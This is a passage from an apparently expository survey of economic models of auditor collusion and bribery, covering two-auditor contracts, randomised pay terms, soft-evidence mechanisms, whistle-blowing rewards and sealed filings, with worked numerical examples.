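The scheme depends on the secret, and it could fail if the second auditor can prove what it knows. If the principal informs the second auditor by letter, the auditor can show the letter to the firm and ask for a bribe of 96, which the firm will pay. The first auditor is then safe again. The principal should therefore pass on the information without giving the second auditor anything it can show. The second auditor could still claim to be informed, but so could any other auditor hoping for a larger bribe.

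The scheme also depends on whether the principal will actually order second audits. If it works, the first auditor is honest, every clean report is true, and a second audit is a waste of 10. A principal who thinks this way will stop ordering them, and auditors who notice will start taking bribes. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when the principal can't commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise may be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud can't change this. A fixed quota of second audits, selected at random by someone who doesn't pay for them, would remove the temptation to skip them.

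### A second auditor who can't be bribed

Using a second auditor as a check is much simpler if that auditor is incorruptible. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may call for random external audits.

In the running example, suppose an incorruptible auditor checks one clean report in ten. The firm then keeps its stake only nine times in ten, so it will pay at most 90 for a clean report. A penalty of 900 gives the first auditor an expected loss of 90, which is enough to deter the bribe. The principal doesn't need to offer a reward or toss a coin. The table compares this with using a corruptible second auditor, whom the principal informs half the time and rewards with 96, and assumes that an incorruptible auditor charges 30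 instead of 10.

| Chance of a second audit after a clean report | Penalty needed if the second auditor is corruptible | Average cost per audit | Penalty needed if the second auditor is incorruptible | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 204 | 14 | 100 | 22 |
| One in five | 804 | 11.6 | 400 | 14.8 |
| One in ten | 1,804 | 10.8 | 900 | 12.4 |

An incorruptible auditor roughly halves the penalty the principal needs, and its higher fee hardly matters when audits are rare. If the heaviest penalty for an auditor is the loss of a licence worth 400, as in the earlier example of restricted competition, the principal could send an incorruptible auditor one time in five but would have to send a corruptible one more often.

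Finding a second auditor is difficult. Bac and Bag (2005), in *Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control*, suggest the press, or an elite body such as Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission. They also report, as the inventors of the 1993 contract had noticed themselves, that the contract may have a second outcome, with collusion, that leaves everyone exactly as well off as honesty does. A principal shouldn't rely on people choosing honesty when they are indifferent, so it makes sense to set the penalty somewhat above the minimum.

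The law sometimes bars outsiders from seeing the evidence. Kofman and Lawarrée give the example of the IRS, the American tax authority, where a congressional committee had investigated bribery and cover-ups among senior managers. IRS staff may not release tax returns outside the Treasury, so an external auditor can hardly investigate them. The best check available is then two insiders who don't know their positions. The same would be true wherever confidentiality limits how many people can see the evidence.

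Bac and Bag find that a principal may gain from collusion even when an incorruptible source, such as the press, operates alongside a corruptible supervisor. Their supervisor has to make an effort to catch an official who sells licences to unqualified applicants. When the penalties are sackings or prison terms, which bring the principal no money, letting the supervisor extract hush money from the official may be cheaper than paying the supervisor a reward. The supervisor works hard in the hope of hush money, and the official sells fewer licences for fear of having to pay it. The principal may even prefer a dishonest supervisor to an honest one. Like the earlier arguments for tolerating bribes, this one is of little use to a principal who needs to know about the fault.

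### Dividing the evidence between auditors

So far both auditors have had access to all the information, but the principal could instead give each of them only part of it. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent, because each regulator has less discretion to use in return for a bribe.

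Information can be worth more when one auditor holds all of it than when two auditors each hold part. Suppose a firm has two defects. It loses 20 if only one comes out, but 100 if both do, because regulators then conclude that its whole safety process is broken. An auditor who knows about both can sell its silence for 100. If two auditors each know about one defect, and neither knows what the other has found, the value to the firm of hiding one defect depends on the other. It is 80 if the other defect comes out, but only 20 if the other doesn't exist or stays hidden. An auditor who wants to be sure of a deal can therefore ask for no more than 20. A reward of 20 for each auditor is then enough, or 40 in all, where a single auditor would have needed 100.

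An auditor might gamble by asking for 80, which the firm would accept only in some circumstances. Laffont and Martimort's result assumes that auditors make only safe offers, ones the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. The result still holds if the timing or the firm's preferences change, but not if auditors make riskier offers. When auditors have a good idea of what their colleagues are finding, gambling becomes more attractive and the case for splitting the audit gets weaker.

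Splitting an audit between two auditors also means giving up the checks that duplication provides. If they examine different areas, neither can contradict the other, so a reward for exposing a false report has no effect. They may also miss a fault that shows up only when the areas are examined together. A principal who can afford three auditors could assign each of them two out of three areas, so that every area has two auditors but no auditor sees the whole firm.

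### When two auditors are no better than one

The simplest way for the auditors to defeat the two-auditor contract is to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the principal has to prevent this communication, as in any prisoner's dilemma. They consider that realistic for a government or a large corporation, which can draw on a big pool of supervisors. It is much less realistic in a small profession where everyone has worked with everyone else. Designing terms that survive a single deal among the firm and both auditors is a separate and harder problem.

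Pairing the same two auditors repeatedly weakens the check in a similar way, even if they never communicate. Suppose firms with a fault always offer each auditor 50. An auditor who reports the fault gains 10 once, the difference between the reward of 60 and the bribe. It then loses an average of 10 on every later audit with the same colleague, because one firm in five has a fault and the colleague will no longer stay silent. Staying silent therefore earns more if the chance of working together again is always above 50%. A reward of 96 raises the immediate gain from reporting to 46, and silence then earns more only if that chance is above 82%. So the principal has reason to set the reward close to the stake, well above the half that a single audit requires, and to change the pairs often.

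A long relationship with the firm is also dangerous. Acemoglu, in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, shows that a monitor and the party it monitors can collude without a side contract if the monitor expects to profit from staying on and the other party can credibly threaten to end that profit. The threat's credibility depends on how the principal interprets a disagreement between the two. If the principal takes disagreement as a sign of a difficult auditor, the firm can get rid of an honest auditor by complaining.

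The contract can also fail if the firm can do favours that cost it nothing. It normally works because money paid to one auditor is not available for the other, so a firm with 100 at stake can't bribe two auditors with 60 each. But it could promise both of them such favours, for example future work worth 70 to each. The reward then has to exceed the value of the best favour the firm can do for each auditor, rather than just half the stake.

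Hard evidence is also essential, because the principal has to know which auditor to reward when two reports disagree. If the finding is a matter of judgement, the principal can't tell, and an auditor could earn 60 by inventing a fault that its honest colleague didn't report. How often to audit may also depend on the kind of evidence. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, compares the frequency of audits with their accuracy and finds that frequency makes no difference when a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can forge evidence, the principal gains from both frequency and accuracy.

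The contract also assumes that an auditor who looks for a fault will always find it, so an auditor who fails to report one must be lying. If an honest first auditor misses one fault in ten, the penalty of 1,804 with a one in ten chance of a second audit costs it about 3 per audit on average, more than its profit of 2. It would have to raise its fee or leave the business, so heavy penalties with rare second audits cost more in practice than they appear to.

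A different reason to hire two auditors is that one may miss something. *Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision* (Xiong, 2022, unpublished) presents a model in which each supervisor finds the evidence independently with some probability and there are no penalties. If that probability is 0.6, at least one of two supervisors finds the evidence 84% of the time. But without a penalty, adding the second supervisor does not reduce what the principal must pay for honesty, and the total reward for a reported fault is the same as with one. Xiong concludes that the principal should add supervisors without limit, but this follows only because supervisors in the model cost nothing until they report something.

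## Stopping all the auditors from joining one deal

Two auditors keep each other honest only if each decides alone what to report. In the example, the firm has 100 at stake, an auditor who exposes a colleague's false report earns 60, and the colleague loses 60. Suppose the firm and both auditors agree that the firm will pay each auditor 10 for a clean report. Because the reports match, the principal pays no reward and imposes no penalty. The firm keeps 80 of its 100, and each auditor is 10 better off than if both had told the truth.

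An auditor who breaks the deal and reports the fault gets 60 from the principal instead of 10 from the firm, so it will keep the deal only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 50. If the bribes are 50 each, a penalty of just over 10 is enough. No court would impose that penalty, but two auditors who each hold proof of the other's earlier false reports can enforce the deal themselves by threatening to reveal it. Raising the reward to 96 raises the necessary penalty from 10 to 46, which may break up a loosely enforced deal but not a binding one.

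If the firm and both auditors can make a binding deal, a principal who uses fixed, known terms can prevent it only by paying the auditors as much as the three would gain from hiding the fault. That gain is 100, so the two auditors must receive 100 between them whenever they both report the fault. If one audit in five has a fault, this adds an average of 20 to the two fees of 10, for a total of 40. A single auditor with a fee and a bounty costs an average of 30, so the second auditor adds a fee and saves nothing.

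### Deals that hold because the parties meet again

Kofman and Lawarrée note that repetition makes collusion more likely. With bribes of 50, a better than even chance of another joint audit was enough to sustain it, but smaller bribes require a longer relationship. If the bribes are 30 each, an auditor who reports the fault gains 30 but loses 6 on average in every later joint audit, so staying silent is more profitable only if the chance of another joint audit is always above 83%.

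Changing which auditors work together helps only if they don't hear how their colleagues behaved on other audits. In a small profession where everyone learns who broke a deal, an auditor thinking of breaking one has to consider the chance of a future audit with any colleague, not just the current partner.

People may collude without discussing it. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, explains that contracts which compare people with each other often have a second stable outcome, in which everyone misbehaves because they expect the others to. The 60-and-60 terms avoid this in a single audit. For other contracts, Glover suggests that the principal promise not to punish anyone who admits their own failing, so they have a way out without informing on a colleague.

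### Making the firm guess the price of silence

A bribe has to be large enough for the auditor to accept, and so far the firm has always known how large that is. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes hiding this amount from the firm. The principal varies what auditors stand to lose by lying, tells each auditor its own terms, and tells the firm only how often each set of terms occurs.

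Suppose a firm can save 40 by skipping a repair but will lose 100 if the auditor reports it. A false report is discovered one time in four, and the auditor then forfeits its pay. An auditor paid 160 would lose 40 on average by lying, so the firm would have to bribe it 40 to stay silent, which would cancel the saving from skipping the repair. If all auditors get the same pay, each must get 160.

Suppose the principal pays 40% of auditors 160 and the rest nothing. The unpaid auditors will take any bribe, and the firm doesn't know which kind it faces.

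| What the firm does | Chance that the auditor accepts | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the repair | – | 0 |
| Skips it and offers nothing | – | −60 |
| Skips it and offers slightly more than 0 | 60% | Just below 0 |
| Skips it and offers 20 | 60% | −12 |
| Skips it and offers slightly more than 40 | 100% | Just below 0 |

A low offer runs a 40% risk of losing 100, and a safe offer uses up the whole saving. The firm therefore makes the repair, and average pay falls from 160 to 64. A finer scale of pay does better still. If g is the gain from the violation, k the loss if the auditor reports it, and q the chance that a false report comes to light, the cheapest scale sets

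share of auditors paid w or less = (k − g) / (k − q × w)

for every w from 0 to g/q. In the example this still leaves 60% of auditors with nothing and spreads the others between 0 and 160. Average pay is then about 37.

Few people would audit for nothing, and unequal pay for equal work looks unfair. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how often auditors are checked instead. The principal could pay everyone 160, check 40% of auditors at the old rate of one report in four, and leave the others unchecked. This would take 10 checks per hundred reports instead of 25. Ortner and Chassang compare this to undercover work, such as a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

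The auditor must not be able to prove its pay terms to the firm. Unproven claims do little harm, because an auditor that would stay silent for a small bribe has every reason to say it needs a large one. The principal also has to stick to the announced mix of high and low pay, even when paying everybody the low rate would be cheaper. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget first and dividing it afterwards.

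These terms deter the firm from creating a fault, but they don't make every auditor honest. If the firm discovers a fault it didn't choose to create, it can offer a tiny bribe and hide the fault 60% of the time, or offer a little over 40 and hide it for certain. Adding a second auditor helps if the principal draws each auditor's terms independently, because both will then be cheap to bribe only 36% of the time.

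Random terms can also backfire when the firm is already unsure how large a bribe an auditor would accept. Auditors differ in how much they mind lying, and the firm can't see this either. Suppose a bribe of x has a (x/100)² chance of overcoming an auditor's scruples, and every auditor also expects to lose 20 by lying. A bribe of 70 then leaves a net gain of 50 and succeeds 25% of the time. If half the auditors instead expect to lose nothing and the other half expect to lose 40, the same bribe succeeds 29% of the time. Ortner and Chassang prove that equal terms are best when the chance of success rises faster and faster as the bribe grows, as it does here, and that random terms are best when the rise slows down.

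A principal is unlikely to know the shape of that curve, but it can learn about it from its auditors' reports. The total number of reported faults is a poor guide, since it falls both when firms behave better and when auditors take more bribes. It is more informative to compare auditors who are on different terms at the same time. Suppose that most auditors are on middling terms and report faults at 5% of firms, while a few on low terms report 2% and a few on high terms report 6%. If firms didn't change their behaviour, auditors split evenly between low and high terms would report faults at 4% of firms on average. Because this is below 5%, a small step towards more varied terms would increase violations. This test works only if auditors respond to their own terms alone, so it fails if they resent the lottery itself.

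### Hiding the firm's terms as well

Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, randomise what happens to the firm along with the auditor's pay. The principal draws one contract from a known menu and tells only the auditor which one it drew. Firm and auditor then both report, and if they disagree both pay a heavy penalty. Their own example is about a manager and the site of a new branch. Multiplied by ten and applied to a firm with a stake of 100, their menu has three equally likely contracts:

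| Contract | Both report the fault | Both report no fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | Firm gets 220, auditor pays 110 | Firm gets 220, auditor pays 110 |
| B | Firm pays 220, auditor gets 110 | No payments |
| C | No payments | Firm pays 220, auditor gets 110 |

When there is a fault and both admit it, these payments average zero for each side. Suppose the firm offers 50 for a joint clean report. An auditor with contract B refuses because it would give up 110, while an auditor with A or C accepts. Compared with telling the truth, the firm gains 50 under A, since it saves its stake but pays the bribe. Under C it also pays 220, so it loses 170. Averaged over the three contracts, the offer costs the firm 40.

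Other offers fail too. Every auditor would accept a bribe above 110, but that is more than the stake. An auditor with C would pay the firm up to 110 to join in a false report, but the firm would still lose at least 10. This resembles a used-car market in which buyers stay away because they can't tell good cars from bad ones.

In Ortner and Chassang's scheme, preventing violations still costs the principal something. Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that a menu of this kind, with no net payment to the auditor, achieves whatever the principal could if it saw the auditor's evidence directly. If the auditor can't pay anything in, the principal can keep its average payments small by making the contracts with a bonus very rare. But the firm must not mind risk and must be able to pay 220 on top of losing its stake. One time in three, a regulator would also have to hand 220 to a firm with a proven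 fault, which would be hard to defend in public.

*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) proposes a scheme that requires no payment from the firm or the inspector. The principal gives each of them a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the inspector reports a fault, the principal pays a prize, slightly larger than the stake, to a party whose number is at least twice the other's. Otherwise neither gets a prize.

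If the bribe is 50 and the prize is 101, an inspector with a number close to 1 wins about half the time, so it expects a little over 50 from reporting and refuses the bribe. The firm then knows that an inspector who accepts doesn't have one of the highest numbers, which improves the firm's own chance of winning. More firms therefore prefer to let the inspector report, and this makes the bribe less attractive to inspectors. The process continues until nobody accepts. Each side wins a quarter of the time, so a reported fault costs the principal about 50, half as much as a fixed reward.

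A trusted go-between can defeat this version by looking at both numbers in private and arranging a cover-up only when both parties would lose. To prevent this, the principal keeps a third random number secret and multiplies it by each party's own number before comparing the result with the other party's number. The go-between then can't tell which numbers will lose. The average cost is still 50, and Clausen and Stapenhurst argue that no scheme that deters bribery can cost less. This limit doesn't seem to apply to Von Negenborn and Pollrich's menu, because the menu takes money from the parties as well as paying them.

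In the basic game, half the money goes to a firm with a fault, which reduces the firm's loss from being caught. The principal can change the odds to favour the inspector. In one version, the inspector receives about 56 on average and the firm 6, but the total rises to about 62.

Both designs deal with one auditor and one firm, and Clausen and Stapenhurst list the case of several monitors as a next step. For larger groups, von Negenborn and Pollrich describe a mechanism by Che and Kim (2006) that leaves the principal with the same revenue whatever the group agrees to report. In the example, this would mean passing the firm's 100 on to the auditors, as in the expensive remedy above. When the parties' information overlaps, as it does for auditors who examined the same firm, the mechanism requires at least three participants and protects only against a deal among all of them.

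### Paying for disclosure of the deal

A principal can also reward an auditor for disclosing that the firm approached it. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) studies a supervisor who knows less than the agent. The two have to talk to strike a deal, and the supervisor learns from what the agent says. For example, an auditor whose tests were inconclusive learns a lot when the firm offers it 70 for a clean report. The principal promises to reward the auditor for passing on this information and to compensate it for what it loses by breaking the deal. The firm foresees this and never approaches the auditor, so the principal never has to pay.

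If breaking a deal costs the auditor 20, a reward of 121 for disclosing the firm's approach outweighs any bribe the firm could afford. Unlike a bounty, this reward adds nothing to the cost of an audit unless a firm makes an approach. However, the firm must lose at least 121 when the auditor discloses an approach, or the two could stage one and share the difference.

The reward also invites blackmail. An auditor can demand money from a firm by threatening to claim falsely that it offered a bribe. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose letting the firm report the threat, which deters the auditor from making it. They find that with carefully chosen rewards, the firm can't use this right to blackmail the auditor in return. Khalil and colleagues are less optimistic and would tolerate some bribery to avoid extortion. Real accusations are harder to judge than those in the model, because the principal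 may have only two contradictory accounts. Requiring a message or a recording before paying the reward would filter out many false claims, but it would also miss approaches made carefully enough to leave no such evidence.

When several people are in on the deal, the principal can reward only the first to report it. Suppose two auditors take 50 each and breaking the deal costs 30. Under the 60-and-60 terms, silence is worth 20 more than reporting, however little an auditor trusts its colleague, because distrust makes silence riskier but equally lowers the chance of earning the reward. Suppose the principal instead pays 60 to whoever reports first, even if the colleague then reports as well. An auditor with an even chance of being first now does better to report if it thinks its colleague is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Leniency programmes for cartels work on the same principle, and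 Felli and Hortala-Vallve cite research on how much leniency it takes to destroy trust inside a cartel.

An auditor may also stay silent out of fear. Chassang and Padró i Miquel consider an agent who can credibly threaten to retaliate against likely whistle-blowers. If the principal investigates only after a disclosure, a firm under investigation knows that somebody talked. The principal therefore has to make investigations a less reliable sign of disclosure. Suppose auditors disclose something at 5% of firms, and the principal investigates all of these and a random 15% of the others. Then the auditor talked at only about one in four of the investigated firms.

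### Deals between experts and deals with the principal

An expert can collude with people other than the firm. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) examines horizontal deals, which are between two experts, and vertical deals, in which the principal bribes one expert against the other. The principal should go ahead with a project only if two separate tests both come out well. The results are soft evidence, and running each test takes effort. One expert can run both tests, or two experts can run one each.

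Suppose the project is equally likely to succeed or fail, each test is right 80% of the time, and running one costs 6. The principal can check a favourable report by seeing whether the project succeeds, but it never learns what would have happened to a project it rejects. The table uses Gromb and Martimort's formulas to show what the experts earn on average beyond the cost of their work.

| Possible side deals | One expert, two tests | Two experts, one test each |
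|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 25 |
| Experts agree in advance not to test | 120 | 62.5 |
| Principal bribes one expert | 120 | 40 |
| Principal bribes one expert, and experts coordinate reports after testing | 120 | 200 |

A single expert is expensive because it needs a large reward to run the second test. After one good result, a second good result would not change its report, and a bad one would leave it unsure what to report. With two experts, the principal can pay only for reports that agree. In the example, each expert gets 25 if both reports are unfavourable and nothing if they conflict.

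That rule is vulnerable to both kinds of deal. If the two experts skip the tests and both report bad news, they collect 25 each, twice what they would earn by testing honestly. The principal can prevent this by giving them different contracts, which costs more but is still cheaper than hiring one expert. If the experts instead run the tests and then coordinate their reports, hiring two is cheaper than hiring one only when the tests are accurate enough.

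The principal can also cheat, by bribing an expert. Suppose both reports are unfavourable and the principal owes the experts 50 in total. It could pay one expert 26 to change its report, owe the other nothing because the reports now conflict, and save 24. The project still doesn't go ahead, so nobody outside notices. Experts who foresee this will not trust a contract that depends on a colleague's report, so the principal has to base each expert's pay on that expert's own report and the outcome. Publishing both reports as submitted removes the principal's incentive to bribe an expert.

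If both kinds of deal are possible, the principal can base pay only on the outcome, and one expert is cheaper than two. Gromb and Martimort attribute this reversal to the principal never learning how rejected projects would have turned out. If the principal sometimes learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded, it can check each expert's advice against the outcome and doesn't need to compare the experts. Two experts then earn 20 in total and one earns 60, whichever side deals are possible. So a principal worried about collusion may gain more from finding out later who was right than from changing the number of experts.

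### Auditors who watch each other for years

Repeated interaction can help colluders, but a principal can also use it. Glover describes contracts that pay a group for its joint results, so that members who expect to work together for a long time keep each other working. These contracts are less effective when one member's effort can replace another's, because the members may take turns working. Two auditors assigned the same examination could do this, since one can run the tests and the other can copy the results.

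Chandrasekher (2015), in *Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents*, gives a stronger result for people who monitor each other indefinitely. A principal employs several agents but can't see how hard they work. The agents can see each other's effort, and their contract requires them to report it. Because nobody can verify these reports, the agents could all shirk and vouch for one another. Chandrasekher constructs contracts under which this collusion fails. As the agents and the principal come to care about the future almost as much as the present, everyone's payoff approaches what it would be if the principal could see the agents' effort.

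This holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning every stable pattern of behaviour in which all threats are credible, so the principal doesn't have to hope that the agents settle on the honest one. The same contract works for all sufficiently patient agents, so the principal doesn't need to know exactly how patient they are. But the model assumes that the relationship has no end date, and the guarantee is weak for people who discount the future heavily or expect to leave soon. An audit team on a three-year engagement is far from these conditions. The misconduct in the model is shirking, and no outside firm offers the agents money. The contracts therefore address auditors who cover for each other's idleness, but not the further problem of a firm with 100 to spend on their silence.

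## Contracting when reports cannot be seen or verified

The two-auditor contract needs hard evidence so that the principal knows whom to reward when the reports disagree. In 1986, Tirole thought that soft evidence, such as a judgement that a firm's safety procedures are weak, would become useless once the supervisor and agent could collude, because they could agree to report anything.

### Asking the firm as well

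Baliga found that Tirole's own later model allows a better result, because the firm also knows what the auditor found and the principal can ask both. Suppose the principal is buying a product. A sound firm spends 300 to make it, while a firm with the fault has cut corners and spends 200. The principal wants to pay each firm what it spends, so hiding the fault is worth 100. A fifth of any side payment disappears in transfer. Firm and auditor report at the same time, and if the firm then delivers, the principal pays:

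| Reports | Firm receives | Auditor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both say there is no fault | 300 | 0 |
| Both say there is a fault | 200 | 80 |
| The reports disagree | 0 | 0 |

Neither side gains by lying alone. If they hide a fault together, the firm gains 100, but even if it passes all of that on, the auditor receives only 80, which it could have had by telling the truth. They can't profit from inventing a fault either, because a sound firm won't deliver for 200 when delivery costs it 300, and the auditor gets nothing without a delivery. Baliga proves that the principal spends the same amount as it would with hard evidence.

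A faulty firm costs the principal 280 instead of 300 only because side payments lose value in transfer. If they lost nothing, the auditor's reward would have to be 100, and the principal would pay 300 in every case. It would still learn of the fault but would save no money.

The contract also gives the principal a reason to cheat. The principal saves at least 280 when the reports disagree, so it would pay the auditor a small sum to contradict the firm. Baliga's solution is to confiscate a large sum from the principal whenever the reports disagree. Khalil and Lawarree, in a working paper on unverifiable signals, say this "burning of money" may be extremely wasteful. They prefer to change the scale of the firm's work, if the information arrives in time. A smaller order can hurt the firm more than it hurts the principal, whereas money is worth the same to both.

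An auditor could also threaten to contradict a sound firm unless it pays. Most real firms have something to lose, unlike the sound firm in the model, which makes no profit and can walk away. An auditor that earns nothing from a clean report also loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, note that Baliga leaves out such opportunism.

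Finally, the firm has to know what the auditor concluded. Suppose the firm reports only on its own condition, and the auditor wrongly faults one sound firm in ten. Then honest reports on sound firms will disagree one time in ten, and each time the firm will lose the sale. Showing the firm the auditor's finding before it reports solves this, but also gives the two a chance to talk.

Auditors' mistakes cause problems even when the firm sees the finding. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* models a supervisor who can be wrong and an agent whose effort affects profit. In this model, hard evidence is better for the principal than soft evidence, and soft evidence is exactly as good as evidence that the supervisor and agent can forge together. A supervisor with soft evidence remains useful only if its signal is accurate enough and side payments lose value in transfer.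 Chiou tests Baliga's result in other ways and finds that a supervisor's career concerns may make collusion worse. The principal may respond by telling future employers less about how the supervisor performed.

### An auditor who is still unsure

Baliga has to assume that some of the bribe is lost. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) derives a similar obstacle to collusion from the auditor's ignorance. The auditor has a clue about the agent but has to propose a deal without knowing the truth.

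A simplified example shows why this helps the principal. Suppose that a suspicion in the report costs a faulty firm 100 and a sound firm 20, in delay and legal fees, and that the auditor thinks the firm is 60% likely to be faulty. An auditor who knew the truth could charge a faulty firm 100 and a sound firm 20 to drop the suspicion, an average of 68. An auditor who doesn't know earns most by asking for 100, which only a faulty firm will pay, and so collects 60 on average. The principal therefore has to outbid an expected payment of 60 instead of 68.

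Supervision still has some value as long as the auditor knows more than the principal but is unsure about the firm. It is useless if the auditor knows nothing, and also if the auditor knows everything, because the auditor and the firm then behave like a single party. The principal does best with an auditor whose information is moderately accurate.

If the auditor doesn't mind risk, the principal can do as well as if it saw the clue directly. The contract is a bet in which an auditor who reports a suspicion wins a prize if the firm turns out to have the fault and pays a fine if the firm turns out to be sound. In the model, the firm reveals which it is by the terms it accepts. With a prize of 30, an auditor whose suspicions are right 80% of the time breaks even at a fine of 120. The break-even fine rises to 570 for an auditor who is right 95% of the time, and to 2,970 at 99%. An auditor who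 dislikes risk will want compensation for such a bet, and extra accuracy then starts to cost the principal more than it brings.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also find that the principal loses nothing by contracting only with the auditor and letting the auditor set the firm's terms. Dealing with the firm directly would only add the ability to promise the firm more if it refuses the auditor's deal. That promise would give the auditor less to gain from hard bargaining, so fewer deals would fall through and the principal would end up worse off. They acknowledge that the result depends on the information structure. In a 2001 paper by Celik, the supervisor can narrow the agent down to a group of possible types, and the principal does strictly better by contracting with both directly.

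### When the firm can still choose to be careful

In those models the firm's condition is settled before anybody signs a contract. Angelucci and Russo study an agent who decides how much effort to make, and their results are less favourable. Suppose again that a precaution costs the firm 10. A project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the firm takes the precaution and 0.2 if it doesn't, and everyone sees the outcome. Half the time the auditor also learns whether the firm took the precaution. Their formulas give the least the principal must pay, on average, to make the firm careful:

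| Arrangement | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No auditor, payment for success only | 13.3 |
| Honest auditor, or hard evidence | 10 |
| Soft evidence, side deals only after the firm has acted | 13.3 |
| Soft evidence, side deals also before it acts, a fifth lost in transfer | 13.0 |

The auditor reports after the firm has acted, so its report cannot change what the firm did. The auditor therefore picks whichever report earns it the most, and it can threaten careful and careless firms alike. The principal learns nothing from the report and does better without an auditor.

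An auditor who arrives earlier and shares in the project's success wants the firm to be careful. The auditor gains by promising not to extort money from a careful firm, and in the models it can keep that promise. Yet the saving in the last row is less than 0.4, and in the model the auditor charges no fee. A fee of 10 would be more than 25 times the saving.

They advise appointing a monitor from the start instead of calling in an auditor afterwards. This advice applies to soft evidence in particular. With hard evidence, the timing of deals makes no difference in their model, and the earlier example of an auditor who refunds its bounty favoured a late appointment. They also find, contrary to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, that the principal should never let the auditor set the firm's pay, because an auditor that receives all the money sends whichever message brings the highest payment.

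Some of this pessimism comes from assuming that the auditor will ignore its finding whenever the finding no longer affects anyone's pay. If the auditor were even mildly reluctant to lie, its reports would be more useful than this assumption implies.

Iossa and Legros (2004), in *Auditing and Property Rights*, propose a way to make an unverifiable opinion costly to fake. The auditor gets an option to buy the right to use the asset it audits, at a price fixed in advance. Suppose the asset is worth 200 if sound and 100 if faulty, the chance of a fault is 0.2, an inspection costs 8 and the option price is 185. Buying without inspecting loses 5 on average, while inspecting first and buying only if the asset is sound earns 4 on average. The auditor therefore inspects, and whether it buys reveals what it found.

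The firm, which currently uses the asset, receives a payment whenever the auditor buys it. If that payment is 70, a precaution that lowers the chance of a fault from 0.35 to 0.2 raises the firm's expected payment by 10.5 and costs it 10. Iossa and Legros don't model bribes, but with these numbers the firm could not profitably bribe the auditor to buy a faulty asset, because the auditor would lose 85 and the firm would gain only 70 from the sale.

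One example is electricity concessions in Argentina, which run for 95 years with bidding for control every ten. An outside bidder who wins pays its bid to the incumbent. The scheme needs an asset that can change hands and an auditor with the money to buy it. It also detects only faults that lower the owner's earnings, so a plant that poisons its neighbours at no cost to its owner would still sell at full price.

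### Paying on what the principal can see

So far the principal has read the reports, even if it couldn't verify them. When another body receives them or the firm edits them first, as when an AI developer redacts an evaluator's report, it can pay only on events that it does see. Such an event is useful only if the auditor's silence makes it more likely. If the auditor forfeits a deposit D when the event occurs, the deposit deters a bribe when

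D × (chance of the event after silence − chance after an honest report) ≥ k × L

where L is again the firm's stake and k the share of a bribe that reaches the auditor. If the two chances are equal, no deposit is large enough.

A later incident is the obvious event to use. Suppose an unrepaired fault causes one a quarter of the time, and k is 1:

| What triggers the loss of the deposit | Chance after silence | Chance after an honest report | Deposit needed | Honest auditor's average loss per audit |
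|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident, if firms repair every reported fault | 1/4 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| An incident, if firms repair half of them | 1/4 | 1/8 | 800 | 20 |
| An incident, followed by opening a sealed report that turns out to be clean | 1/4 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

In the second row, honest auditors lose 20, twice their fee, because of their clients' neglect. A sealed filing avoids this. As soon as the auditor finishes its report, it gives the unedited version to an outside keeper, who opens it only after an incident or another agreed trigger. The auditor then risks its deposit only if its original report was clean.

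Sealed filings also deter firms from editing reports. For example, a firm might save 100 by deleting a finding. If the keeper opens one filing in ten at random to compare it with the published version, and a firm that is caught bears the original loss of 100 and pays a fine of 900, the expected gain from deleting the finding is zero. Random openings also protect the auditor from retaliation, like the random investigations discussed earlier with *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014).

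Secrecy makes bribes riskier for the firm as well. A firm that pays for silence can't see what the auditor filed, so the auditor may take the money and report the truth anyway. Whoever keeps the reports should therefore never give the auditor a stamped copy, because the auditor could use it to prove to the firm what was filed.

A flag that two reports disagree is of limited use in deterring bribes. Suppose a clerk reads both auditors' reports and tells the principal only whether they match, so the principal has to treat the two auditors alike. An auditor who expects an honest colleague will refuse a bribe only if agreement pays at least as much as disagreement plus the bribe. An auditor who expects a silent colleague will refuse only if disagreement pays at least as much as agreement plus the bribe. No pair of payments can meet both conditions, so the principal cannot deter the bribe in both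 cases.

The clerk can solve this by handling the money. With the earlier reward and penalty of 60 each, it transfers 60 from the auditor who hid the fault to the one who reported it. The two amounts cancel out, so the principal can't tell even from the bill that the auditors disagreed. A flag raised when the firm's report differs from the auditor's can't detect bribery, because a firm and the auditor it bribed will file the same false report.

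All this depends on the clerk or keeper, whom a firm with 100 at stake could also bribe. Adding someone to watch the keeper, and someone else to watch that person, doesn't help much. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians without ethical motives, in which any two neighbours can bargain away a punishment. In this model, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. The keeper should at least have no other business with the firm, and the principal can lodge reports whose contents it already knows to test the keeper.

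### Mediated audits

A mediator can also help by hiding the agent's report from the principal, because a principal who trusts every clean report will stop ordering audits. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, studies this problem for a principal who can't commit to auditing. The agent reports to the mediator, who draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, and then decides whether to audit.

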